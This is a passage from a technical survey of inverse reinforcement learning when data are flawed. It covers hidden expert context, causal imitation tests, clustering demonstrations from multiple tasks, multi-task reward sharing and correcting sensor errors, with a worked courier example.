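| Navigation | Lacks two facts, for two turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | Sees all but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Sees time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Sees time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Sees all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
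| Intensive care | Sees time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Sees time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the one-turn task, an agent moves up to a central square and then goes left or right depending on a fact that only the expert knows. The learner's data contain only positions. Ordinary IRL predicts 99.9% of the actions outside the square, so nearly all its errors occur in the square, where the hidden fact matters. The fitted perturbations add reward for the correct turn there and little elsewhere. They also form two groups, one for each value of the hidden fact, or four when there are two independent hidden facts. An analyst could use the perturbations' locations and groupings as clues to the missing information.

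The sizes of z in the two-turn tasks, 1.1 and 2.7, fit the number of hidden facts, but z measures reward, not information. In both tasks, each trajectory needs a push at the same two places. When both turns always go the same way, one wide bump may be able to cover both places, which would make z smaller in that task because of the choice of bumps.

The cancer simulator has 30 monthly decisions about whether to give chemotherapy. As Benac and colleagues hide more of the patient's state, the required perturbation rises from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65. The fit is slightly worse in the versions with more hidden, so matching the first version's fit would probably require even larger perturbations. With time as the only input, ordinary IRL does badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method places large perturbations near those months. None of the three versions includes the whole state, so the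 experiment doesn't show how large the perturbation would be with a complete record.

The intensive-care data cover 1,684 admissions of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians gave intravenous fluid, a drug to raise blood pressure, both or neither. Compared with using time alone, adding weak predictors hardly changed the size of z, while adding all the recorded variables cut it by more than half. So the method responds to how useful the missing variables are, not just how many there are. The remaining 5.63 could reflect bedside observations missing from the database, disagreement between clinicians, or both.

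Benac and colleagues compare their accuracy of about 90% with 50–60% for the strongest earlier methods on the same task. The comparison favors their method because it fits z to the same actions it is scored on. With 30 bumps and four possible actions, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers and only about 59 decisions on average. The penalty keeps most of these numbers small, but the 90% still measures how well the method fits past decisions rather than how well it would predict the next patient's treatment.

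Minimum-perturbation IRL does not recover the missing values. It would show that the courier's days differ, but not that the difference was rain. It also doesn't correct the shared reward, which stays at 1.05. Its perturbations depend on recorded actions, so they can't help plan a walk on a new day.

The method also assumes that the experts act nearly optimally. On dry days the courier is indifferent between routes and picks one at random. If each recording contains a single walk, the method attributes every random choice to missing context, so its result can't settle any doubt about the experts. Placing the bumps also becomes difficult when the state has many variables. The same variation might instead come from several people with different rewards, which the next section covers.

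### When a learner can do without the context

Research on *causal imitation* examines when a learner can do as well as the expert without ever seeing what the expert saw. The analyst supplies a causal diagram that includes the variables missing from the record, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of drones that film a motorway from above. The learner must decide when a car should accelerate. The driver can see the tail light of the car in front, but the drone can't. In a simplified version, the car in front brakes half the time, and the driver accelerates exactly when it isn't braking, which always keeps a good distance. A learner that copies only how often the driver accelerates will do so at random, half the time, and will keep a good distance only half the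 time.

IRL does no better, even if the learner knows that the reward depends on distance. In the footage, a good distance follows whether or not the driver accelerates, so the learner concludes that both actions are equally good. Any policy then seems to match the driver, including one that always accelerates, although that policy would earn half the driver's reward. The same problem would arise with a courier whose gap is 4 on wet days and −4 on dry days. Half the walks would follow the pavement, so the learner would infer a gap of 0.

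Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test for a single decision. Erase every arrow that leaves the action. Then look for a set Z of variables, all visible to the learner before it acts, that makes the action and the reward independent in the altered diagram:

(Y ⊥ X | Z) with the arrows out of X removed

X is the action and Y the reward. Once those arrows are removed, any remaining link between X and Y comes from causes they share, and the test is whether Z blocks all such links. If such a set exists, the learner matches the expert by copying P(x | z), how often the expert chooses each action at each value of Z. If none exists, no policy matches the expert in every situation that fits the diagram, although particular data may still make imitation possible.

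The tail light fails the test because it affects both the driver's action and the reward, creating a link between the two that the positions and speeds in the footage don't block. If the driver reacted to the light but the light didn't affect the reward, copying the driver from positions and speeds alone would succeed.

Other columns can sometimes replace the missing one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner that has cameras but no microphone. The positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds, so a learner that sees all three can reproduce the driver's actions exactly. Without the side camera, no policy gets more than half the driver's reward. For the courier, a humidity log from the office might replace the weather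 data if it tracked the rain closely enough.

Kumor and colleagues also extended the test to sequences of decisions, working backwards from the last one. A learner that lacks the context for an early decision can still match the expert if its later decisions make the early one irrelevant to the reward.

These driving examples are built so that the learner loses half the reward because of one hidden variable. Bareinboim and colleagues also measured the loss in ordinary cases by drawing 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In the three diagrams that allow imitation, a learner with inputs chosen by the causal test came within 0.04% to 0.05% of the expert's average reward. Using all the available variables, or only the visible direct causes of each action, raised the difference to at most 0.27%. A failed test therefore means that the loss could be large, but it may also be small.

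### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

Passing the imitation test does not mean that the data identify the reward, which someone might need for planning on a different road. Suppose there is no hidden tail light and the driver's reward is distance multiplied by an unknown number α. The footage is the same for every α, so nobody can calculate any policy's expected reward from it. A learner that copies the driver still earns the same reward as the driver, because it produces the same distances. Zhang and colleagues give a reverse example, in which a learner could work out the effect of every action if the reward were recorded, but could not match an expert who used hidden information.

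Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IRL to data of this kind. The learner chooses a policy π, and an imagined opponent chooses whichever allowed reward r makes that policy look worst beside the expert:

ν* = min_π max_r Σ r(x, z) · (ρ(x, z) − ρ_π(x, z))

The sum covers all combinations of actions x and visible inputs z. ρ is how often each combination occurs in the demonstrations, and ρ_π is how often it would occur under π. If ν* is zero or negative, the policy does at least as well as the expert under every allowed reward. The opponent's r is a worst case, so it should not be treated as an estimate of what the expert wanted.

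The hard part is estimating ρ_π, because the learner has to predict the results of a policy that nobody followed. Ruan and colleagues prove that it can do this if its inputs pass the sequential test and removing any one of them would make the test fail. An unnecessary input can make the prediction impossible, so it isn't safe to include every column by default.

A test of the method used measurements from real motorway traffic and a reward function defined by the researchers. Causal IRL scored highest, causal copying matched the expert, and ordinary copying and ordinary IRL both scored lower. Causal IRL also used the fact that the reward was monotone, which may explain part of its lead over causal copying.

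A later paper by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, covers tasks where the analyst has no further causal knowledge. The learner's options depend on what the hidden context affects besides the action.

| The hidden context also affects | What the learner can do |
|---|---|
| Neither reward nor transitions | Use standard IRL |
| Reward only | Put bounds on the reward and seek a policy that matches the expert in the worst case |
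| Transitions only | Do the same with bounds on the transitions |
| Both | No policy is certain to match the expert |

For rewards between 0 and 1, the bounds are

r̃ · P(x | s) ≤ R(s, x) ≤ r̃ · P(x | s) + 1 − P(x | s)

R(s, x) is the average reward if everyone took action x in state s, r̃ is the average reward when the expert took it, and P(x | s) is how often the expert took x in s. The data don't include how x would have turned out on the other occasions, so the reward there could be anything from 0 to 1.

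Suppose a patient who gets the right treatment has an outcome worth 1. The 75% of patients who received B all did well, so giving B to everyone is worth between 0.75 and 1. Giving A to everyone is worth between 0.25 and 1. Data from more patients would not narrow either range. In the worst case, no policy that ignores blood pressure achieves more than 0.75, while the doctors achieve 1.

The courier's weather belongs in the "reward only" row, because rain changes how unpleasant the grass is but not where a step leads. Still, Ruan and colleagues' argument rules out a guarantee for a single choice of this kind. In a longer task, a learner may be able to make up the loss by reaching better states than the expert did.

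### Longer tasks

Some methods try to infer the missing context from the rest of the trajectory. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, train a model to estimate the information the expert had. This could help with the courier if, say, the courier walked more slowly in the rain. Shao and colleagues use the earlier part of a trajectory as an *instrument*, a quantity that helps predict the current state but is unrelated to the current hidden noise. Their method outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated robot tasks.

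*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applied the causal test to tasks with a thousand or more steps. In one of them, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, while the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading predicts the expert's turns during the demonstrations, but a learner that relies on it steers into walls when the wind changes. The causal test excludes the compass from the learner's inputs, and the learner does better without it.

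Running the full test over so many steps is impractical, so Tagor and colleagues use a fixed window of recent steps. Using this window is correct if hidden influences last a limited time and the causes work the same way throughout. Their two new methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods without the causal test almost never succeeded. Earlier causal methods reached 13% to 71% of the expert's success rate in the large maze.

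Tagor and colleagues knew the correct diagram because they had added the hidden influences to the simulations. Someone with a real dataset has to draw the diagram from what they know about the task, and a missing arrow can let the wrong inputs pass the test. One of the two methods, Causal SQIL, assigns a reward of 1 to every expert step and 0 to every learner step. These rewards are enough to train a good imitator, but they don't estimate what the expert was trying to achieve.

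## Demonstrations of other tasks in the data

How a learner should handle the gardener's walks in the courier's file depends on the purpose of the data. A researcher studying how people use the grounds wants both the gardener's and the courier's rewards, so the learner has to sort the walks by task and fit a reward to each group. A company building a delivery robot wants only the courier's reward, so the learner only has to find the courier's walks or limit the influence of the rest.

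A single reward fitted to both the courier's and the gardener's walks describes neither person's task correctly. Suppose the recordings show the courier stopping at the office door and the gardener stopping at a shed 50 metres further along the path. The learner assumes that the reward falls with the squared distance from an unknown destination c, so that P(x) ∝ e^(−b(x−c)²) for a stopping point x. The best estimate of c is then the average stopping point. If 20% of the walks are the gardener's, this estimate is 10 metres past the door, where nobody stopped, and a robot that maximises the fitted reward would leave every parcel there.

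### Sorting demonstrations with expectation maximisation

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, treat the task behind each demonstration as missing data, which allows EM to do the sorting. There are K tasks. Task j has reward weights θⱼ and accounts for a share ρⱼ of the demonstrations. The expectation step computes the probability that demonstration τᵢ belongs to task j:

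zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ · P(τᵢ | θⱼ) / Σₗ ρₗ · P(τᵢ | θₗ)

P(τᵢ | θⱼ) is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the actions in τᵢ. The maximisation step then chooses the shares and weights that maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ · [ln ρⱼ + ln P(τᵢ | θⱼ)]

The two terms in the bracket share no parameters, so the learner can maximise them separately. The new ρⱼ is the average of zᵢⱼ over all demonstrations. The new θⱼ comes from ordinary IRL on all demonstrations, each weighted by zᵢⱼ, and any IRL method that accepts weights will work.

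The rounds past ten lawns show what the expectation step does. As before, the courier's gap is 2, the gardener's is −2, and 80% of the rounds are the courier's. Each pavement choice is e² times as likely under the courier's reward as under the gardener's, and each lawn choice is e² times less likely. For a round with k pavement choices, the odds in favour of the courier are therefore

(0.8/0.2) · e^(4k − 20)

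With nine pavement choices, the odds are about 35 million to one. With five, the round is equally likely under both rewards, so the probability stays at 80%, but only about one round in 300 is this ambiguous. With four, the odds are 4 · e^(−4) ≈ 0.073, so the probability is about 7%.

In practice, EM also has to estimate the gaps. If it starts from gaps of 0.5 and −0.5 and equal shares, one cycle on a large file gives gaps of 1.99 and −1.39 and assigns 77.8% of the rounds to the courier. A second cycle gives gaps of 2.01 and −1.94 and assigns 79.7% to the courier.

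Sorting this way requires several choices per demonstration. K tasks with one gap each have 2K − 1 unknowns (K gaps and K − 1 shares), while rounds of m choices supply only m independent frequencies. Two tasks therefore need at least three choices per round. With one choice per round, the data supply only one frequency, which is why the variance test also failed in that case.

EM can also get stuck if both gaps start at the same value, because every round then has the same probabilities and the clusters never separate. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues start from random weights. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) instead cluster the demonstrations by feature totals and start EM from those groups. For the courier's file, this would mean grouping rounds by how much grass they crossed.

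After clustering, the learner may need to act on a new demonstration without being sure which task it belongs to. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the cluster rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Because expected value is linear in the reward, planning with this average gives the highest expected reward under the uncertainty. For a round with five pavement choices, the averaged gap is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2. The averaged reward is useful for making a decision, but it matches neither person's reward. EM also doesn't label its clusters, so someone has to work out which one is the courier's, and the largest cluster may not be the one the owner wants.

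### When the number of tasks is unknown

EM needs K in advance. An alternative is to give each demonstration its own reward, with a prior shared by all the rewards and learned from the whole dataset. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) describes work by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf that does this. The approach suits short demonstrations of related tasks, because each reward is estimated partly from the other demonstrations.

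This borrowing can make the estimate for an unusual task worse. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean 1.2 and spread 1.6, matching the gaps in the courier's file. The prior lowers the best-fitting gap for a round with nine pavement choices from 2.20 to 1.92, and raises the gap for a gardener's round with one pavement choice from −2.20 to −1.38. The gardener's estimate moves much further because most of the file belongs to the courier. The prior also doesn't group the rounds, so the learner cannot combine all the gardener's evidence into one estimate.

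Choi and Kim group the demonstrations without fixing the number of groups. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior under which a demonstration can join an existing task or start a new one:

- P(existing task j) ∝ nⱼ · P(τ | Rⱼ)
- P(new task) ∝ α · (the average of P(τ | R) over the prior for rewards)

Here nⱼ is the number of other demonstrations already in task j, and α controls how readily new tasks appear. The method repeatedly reassigns each demonstration by this rule and adjusts each task's reward in turn. It collects many samples of the complete grouping, which show how certain the grouping is.

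Suppose the learner knows the courier's and the gardener's gaps and has assigned 80 rounds to one and 20 to the other. A new round has five pavement choices. If α is 1 and every pavement share is equally likely for a new task, the probability that someone else made this round is 22%. After ten such rounds, the data almost certainly include a third task.

The user still influences the number of tasks by choosing α. At α = 1, the prior mean is about five tasks in 100 demonstrations.

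Choi and Kim compared their method with EM on a simulated motorway with three drivers who had different rewards. The table gives the inverse learning error.

| Method | Tasks found | Error on the dataset | Error on a new demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit to each demonstration | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM with up to 3 clusters | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM with up to 6 clusters | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
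| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when the maximum number of clusters was set to the true number of drivers. It found only 2.2 clusters on average, so it often merged two drivers, which gave far worse results than not grouping at all. Extra clusters helped it recover from a bad starting point, so someone who uses EM should allow more clusters than expected and try several starting points.

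When there were few trajectories per reward in a second test on small gridworlds, both clustering methods sorted the demonstrations poorly and had about the same error as separate fits. Choi and Kim's method also assumes that the task stays the same throughout a demonstration.

### Grouping by behaviour before learning rewards

EM and the Dirichlet process group demonstrations by which reward explains them, so a poor reward model leads to poor groups. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) instead group the demonstrations before learning any rewards. They train a neural network to map each trajectory to a point, so that similar trajectories lie close together. During training, each trajectory passes through the network twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the network learns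 to place the two resulting points close together and other trajectories further away. A second algorithm links neighbouring points to form groups, whose number need not be set in advance. An ordinary IRL method then learns a reward for each group.

The tests used five simulated robots, each with three or six tasks and 100 demonstrations per task. The main comparison was with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns the tasks and the behaviour for each together. It must be given the number of tasks and a few labelled examples. The clustering score is 1 for a perfect match with the true tasks. The reward distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. The distances are for the better of two versions of the new method and the best of three settings of Ess-InfoGAIL.

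| Robot | Clustering, behaviour-first | Clustering, Ess-InfoGAIL with correct K | Reward distance, behaviour-first | Reward distance, Ess-InfoGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Pushing arm | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| One-legged hopper | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Running "cheetah" | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

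The new method sorted the demonstrations better on four robots and equally well on the fifth. For the hopper, however, the sorting was perfect but the learned reward was still at a distance of 0.56 from the true one, which is closer to the distance of an unrelated reward than to zero. Correct sorting removes the problem of mixed data, but each group still has the usual ambiguity of IRL, so the rewards need to be tested even when the clustering score is good.

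The clustering can be easy. On the pushing arm and the hopper, a standard clustering algorithm given the number of tasks also sorted the original trajectories perfectly. The network helped more with the reaching arm and the walker, whose tasks overlap.

The reaching arm had six targets, but the method found twelve groups of demonstrations, two for each target, because the elbow could bend either way. The true reward depends only on the distance from fingertip to target, so the two groups are different ways of doing the same task. Mone and colleagues regard the split as useful because it lets the user choose a posture. However, each group's reward also penalised the other posture, and the average distance between these rewards and the true reward was 0.71. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target reduced this to 0.54.

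Grouping by behaviour could split the courier's walks in the same way if the courier sometimes went round the lawn clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise. It could also merge two people who take the same route for different reasons. Mone and colleagues warn that groups of very unequal size are harder to find, and a dataset with a small amount of data from other tasks has such groups. Their tests used equal numbers of demonstrations per task.

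### Changes of task within a demonstration

Assigning each recording to one task fails when the task changes partway through. When the courier runs an errand at the last two lawns of every round, as in the earlier example, EM assigns the whole round to the courier, and the courier's inferred gap falls to 0.99.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, assign each step separately. Their model, PRISM, uses a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the trajectory so far. At each step t, the network outputs a probability fₖ for each task k, and the expectation step combines it with the action:

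zₜₖ = fₖ · πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) / Σⱼ fⱼ · πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

πₖ is the Boltzmann policy for task k. The maximisation step trains the network to predict these probabilities and refits each reward with the steps weighted by them. Sheng and colleagues prove that these are separate problems, so no approximation is needed to split them.

Most of the information about the task comes from the history rather than from a single step. If the network assigns 80% probability to the courier's main task, one lawn choice lowers this to 35%. If it has learned that errands usually happen at the last two lawns and assigns the main task only 10% probability there, the same choice lowers it to 1.5%. Earlier models used only the previous step's task or a short, fixed-length window of history.

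In a test with known rewards, a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid headed for a goal but became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. PRISM had an average value error of 2.40 for the goal reward and 5.60 for the giving-up reward, compared with 2.06 and 6.74 for a method with a single reward. Modelling the switches between aims therefore did not help in this test if a user wants only the main task, since the single-reward method recovered the goal reward slightly better.

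Sheng and colleagues then used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. With three tasks, PRISM learned one reward that led to the water, one that led home and one for exploring. Its average held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier switching method. On video of people operating a robot arm, the four tasks PRISM learned corresponded to approaching an object, gripping it, carrying it and idling. The true rewards are unknown in both datasets, so the learned rewards could be judged only by how well they predict behavior and whether they can be interpreted.

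Part of the predictive gain may arise because the network's input at each step of the maze and grid experiments includes the action taken at that step. The network can therefore favour whichever task best explains that action, which makes the held-out likelihood look better than it would in a real forecast. This could also explain why the likelihood on the robot data kept rising with every task added, from −1.81 with two tasks to −0.82 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose four tasks because the segments became too short to interpret with more. PRISM also needs a finite list of states and a model of how actions change them, so they had to divide the robot video into 2,048 types of image.

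### Students and patients

Islam's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, clusters students learning probability with tutoring software. For each practice problem, students chose to solve it alone, solve it with the tutor or read a worked solution. The EM method, EM-EDM, groups students and learns a policy for each group, using 142 measurements as the state.

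With 53 students, EM-EDM predicted 79.5% of the choices correctly, compared with 73.7% for the same method with a single group. When it learned from 24 students in one term and predicted the choices of students in a later term, it got 74.5% right, compared with 66.9% with a single group. However, the 24 students formed five groups, two of which had only two members. The formula that assigns students to groups also uses their own choices. If Islam used it to assign the later students, as the description suggests, the method had already used the choices it then predicted.

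The results were less consistent for patients at risk of septic shock. Clustering raised the F1 score, a measure of prediction accuracy, from 0.63 to 0.78 on the largest of three hospital datasets, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.61 on another. Islam attributes this to the smaller datasets having less variety.

THEMES, another method in the thesis, divides each recording into phases before clustering. In a test on four terms of tutoring data, it predicted 76.3% of choices, compared with 70.5% for EM-EDM. This supports the idea that students' strategies change during a session. But Islam scored all these methods by how well they predicted actions, because nobody knows the true rewards of students or doctors. Better prediction shows that the groups behave differently, which they could do even if they wanted the same things.

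### Keeping only one task

A user who wants one reward needs a way to identify the right task. The safest information comes from outside the choices, such as a delivery log that shows which rounds were the courier's. If the log covers only some rounds, the rounds it covers form a small *trusted set*. Ten trusted rounds contain 100 choices and give an estimate of the courier's gap with a standard error of about 0.31. That may be enough for a rough estimate, and the user can judge the remaining rounds against it.

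A classifier can do the judging by learning to tell trusted rounds from unlabelled ones. Its raw output needs correcting, because most of the unlabelled rounds are also the courier's. Suppose there are 100 trusted rounds and 1,000 unlabelled ones, of which 800 are the courier's. Even for a round with nine pavement choices, a perfect classifier gives only an 11% probability that it came from the trusted set. A cut-off at 50% would discard every round. The correct formula is

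P(courier) = s · (n_U / n_T) · c / (1 − c)

where c is the classifier's output, n_T and n_U are the numbers of trusted and unlabelled rounds, and s is the courier's share of the unlabelled rounds. It gives almost 100% for nine pavement choices, 80% for five and 7% for four, the same as EM. The classifier never needs a reward for the gardener, but the user has to know s. The data at least limit it, because a value above 0.8 would give some rounds a probability greater than 1. The formula also assumes that the trusted rounds are typical of the courier's rounds. If they all come from dry days, the classifier will reject wet ones.

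When there are no trusted rounds, the learner can treat reliability as a hidden quantity and infer it together with the reward. Zheng and colleagues developed a method of this type in 2014. In a simple version, each round either follows the main reward or consists of coin tosses, and EM estimates the probability of each. On the courier's mixed file, this version starts from the pooled gap of 0.99 and converges to 2.14, close to the true value of 2, although coin tosses describe the gardener poorly.

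The small excess arises because the method also gives a low weight to some of the courier's own rounds. A round with six pavement choices looks more like coin tosses than like the courier's usual choices, so its lawn choices count for less. Stricter selection makes this worse. Keeping only rounds with nine or ten pavement choices removes the gardener almost completely but gives a gap of 2.80, because the filter in effect creates a selective loss of the courier's lawn choices. Choosing rounds by date, person or device avoids this as long as those are unrelated to the courier's preferences.

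Selecting demonstrators by outcome can have a similar effect. Islam kept 53 of 128 students as expert demonstrators because their test results rose to a higher band or stayed in the top one. Islam notes that some students aim to finish quickly instead of learning as much as possible. Such students would probably gain less, so the filter may exclude them along with students who tried to learn but did poorly. The learned rewards then describe successful learners, which suits a tutoring system but not a study of what students want.

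Islam's thesis also includes newer ways of selecting and weighting data by quality. Weaker demonstrations reduced performance when added without ranking but became useful once ranked. These tests again measured predicted actions, and such tests can miss errors in the reward. For example, a learner with a gap of 2.14 predicts that walkers take the pavement on 89.5% of walks, and the true figure is 88.1%. The filter that inflates the gap to 2.80 raises the prediction only to 94.3%.

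### Different tasks or missing context

The main objection to clustering is that it can find tasks that do not exist. The courier described earlier has a gap of 4 on wet days and 0 on dry days. If half the days are wet and each recording covers one day's ten choices, EM finds two clusters with gaps of 4 and 0. It sorts almost 99% of days correctly by weather, although the file does not record the weather. Two couriers, one with each gap, would produce exactly the same file.

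The mistake matters most when someone then deletes a cluster. If wet days were the minority, the owner might take them for a different task and remove them, and the learner would then infer that the courier doesn't care about grass.

Minimum-perturbation IRL would make the opposite mistake and attribute two people's different aims to missing context. A cluster label is mathematically a context variable, so a good fit can't be used to tell different aims from missing context. The two explanations differ in what determines the label on a new day, so the learner should check the forecast if it's the weather and ask who is walking if it's the person.

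*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* gives the example of a driver on the way to lunch who leaves the motorway when an electronic toll comes into force. The paper treats this as a switch to another intention with its own reward, but it could also be a case of missing information. If the record included the toll, a single reward with a weight on money could explain both routes. It could also predict what the driver would do at a different price, which two separate route preferences could not.

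The same question applies to Sheng and colleagues' mice. A mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so leaving the water after a drink made sense even for a mouse that wanted only water. A single reward might explain some of the switching if the state included the time since the last drink. Sheng and colleagues did not include such a model in their comparison. Fitting one and comparing its predictions with those of the three-task version would show how much of the switching a single reward leaves unexplained.

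Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter for the courier's file:

- *Who made the recordings.* If the same person appears in both clusters, different people cannot be the explanation, though one person may still have two tasks.
- *An outside variable.* If the cluster matches a weather log on 99% of new days, the weather explains it. If the clusters were two people whose shifts had nothing to do with the weather, the match would be about 50%.
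- *A refit.* With the weather added to the state, a single reward should predict new days as well as two clusters do. If two clusters still predict better, some other difference remains.
- *An experiment.* Someone could water the lawn on a dry day. A courier who avoids wet grass would switch to the pavement, while someone with a different task would have no reason to.

The experiment is the most convincing because it changes the context but keeps the task the same. Asking the courier takes less effort and may be enough.

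### When data from other tasks helps

If each demonstration is labeled with its task, data from other tasks can improve the learned reward instead of distorting it. The simplest way is to estimate transition probabilities from all the data and still fit each task's reward separately. For example, a gardener's walks show where each step leads just as well as a courier's do.

People's preferences can also share a structure. Suppose Ana and Ben have walked past three lawns many times. Ana's gaps are 1, 2 and 2, and Ben's are −2, 0 and −2. For both of them, the gap at the third lawn equals the gap at the first plus half the gap at the second. If the same pattern holds for the courier, whose gaps at the first two lawns are 2 and 1, then the courier's gap at the third is 2.5, although the courier has never been there. Identifying the pattern requires people with different preferences, because if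 Ben's gaps were twice Ana's, many patterns would fit them both.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to many tasks. It models each person's log-odds of choosing each action as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. The learner estimates the patterns from the pooled data and also estimates a set of weights for each person. It then computes a reward for each pattern and combines these rewards using a person's weights to get that person's reward. The amount of slow computation therefore depends on the number of patterns, not the number of people.

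They tested this on simulated navigation, driving and recommendation tasks. The table shows how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones in states where the method had no data for the task. There were 128 tasks with 500 decisions each.

| Simulation | Shared patterns | Separate fit for each task | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Navigation | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
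| Recommendations | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

On driving, clusters did as well as shared patterns, but they did worse on the other two because people in the same cluster must share one reward. Fitting a single reward to everyone did poorly in a separate test that varied the amount of data, and pooling demonstrations helped only when the method let the tasks differ.

Tran, Wan and colleagues also deleted data from the tasks that were most informative about particular patterns. Errors in those patterns rose much more than when they deleted the same amount of other data. So even with many tasks, the people who visit each state must together have preferences varied enough to reveal every shared pattern.

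The recommendation test also measured how well the rewards performed after the environment changed to hide each user's favourite type of content. The shared-pattern method kept its performance as users moved into situations absent from their own data, while two methods that fitted each task separately lost about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of time spent there. All three simulations had known rewards and correct task labels, and Tran, Wan and colleagues leave tests on real behaviour to future work. With mixed data, the labels would first have to come from clustering, and any clustering mistakes would carry over into the learned rewards.

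Sharing patterns fills in missing behaviour, but it doesn't remove the basic ambiguity of IRL. Tran, Wan and colleagues obtain a unique reward by assuming that they know its average over actions in every state under some fixed policy. This resembles the condition that a known policy has zero expected reward.

Data from other tasks can reduce the ambiguity directly if the tasks share part of the reward. The delivery file alone could not show whether the courier minds only grass or distance too, although this would make a large difference to the courier's behaviour at the building with the 200-metre pavement. If the courier also walks past that building to lunch, a few labelled lunch walks would be enough to tell. This works only if distance and grass each have the same weight on both trips. A courier who hurries with parcels but strolls to lunch would have different weights for each trip,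 and combining the two files would again produce a compromise.

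## Errors made by sensors

A wrong reading can come from the learner's sensors or the demonstrator's, and the learner has to handle the two differently. If the learner's camera shows a courier walking on the grass when the courier was on the pavement, the learner has to infer the true route. If the courier avoided the grass because they wrongly thought it was wet, the recorded route is correct, and the learner has to explain it by what the courier believed.

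In the courier example, the gap is 4 on wet days and 0 on dry days, and half of all days are wet. Suppose the courier can't judge the grass by eye and relies on a gauge at the gate that is right on 80% of days. When the gauge reads "wet", the courier expects a gap of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 and takes the pavement on 96.1% of walks. When it reads "dry", the courier expects a gap of 0.8 and takes the pavement on 69.0% of walks. A learner that has the gauge readings and knows their accuracy can recover the true gaps of 4 and 0. An analyst who replaces the readings with exact weather records gets gaps of 2.27 and 1.07, as if the courier avoided dry grass too. These estimates are wrong, even though the weather records are more accurate than the gauge, because the courier acted on the gauge.

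In 2011, Choi and Kim extended IRL to demonstrators who cannot fully observe their surroundings. Such a demonstrator holds a belief b(s), the probability of each state s, and revises it after taking action a and observing o:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The learner looks for a reward that makes the recorded actions good choices given what the demonstrator believed at the time. It therefore needs a model of the demonstrator's sensors, and it has to plan over beliefs, which takes far more computation than planning over states.

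### Reversing a known error rate

When the learner's own sensor is at fault, the correction goes into the observation model. For two routes, this model consists of two error rates. Let a be the share of pavement walks that the camera records on the lawn, and b the share of lawn walks that it records on the pavement. If the true pavement share is p, the recorded share is

q = (1 − a) · p + b · (1 − p)

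and solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the misread file, q is 80.5% and both error rates are 10%. The formula gives (0.805 − 0.1)/0.8 = 88.1%, which restores the gap of 2. A different assumed rate gives a different gap:

| Assumed misreading rate | Corrected pavement share | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 5% | 83.8% | 1.65 |
| 10% | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| 15% | 93.5% | 2.67 |
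| 20% | 100.8% | Impossible |

A camera that misreads 20% of walks could have produced this file only by chance, no matter how much the courier dislikes grass. The file therefore rules out error rates above about 19.5%, but is consistent with any lower rate.

If the 10% error rate came from 200 test readings, 20 of them wrong, its 95% interval is 5.8% to 14.2%, which puts the gap between 1.70 and 2.51. That range leaves out the uncertainty from the limited number of walks. With 1,000 walks, that uncertainty adds a standard error of 0.15, compared with 0.19 from the test readings, so extra test readings would help more than extra walks. Even if the error rate were known exactly, 1,000 walks from this camera would determine the gap only as well as about 430 accurately recorded walks, because misreading destroys information that no correction can restore.

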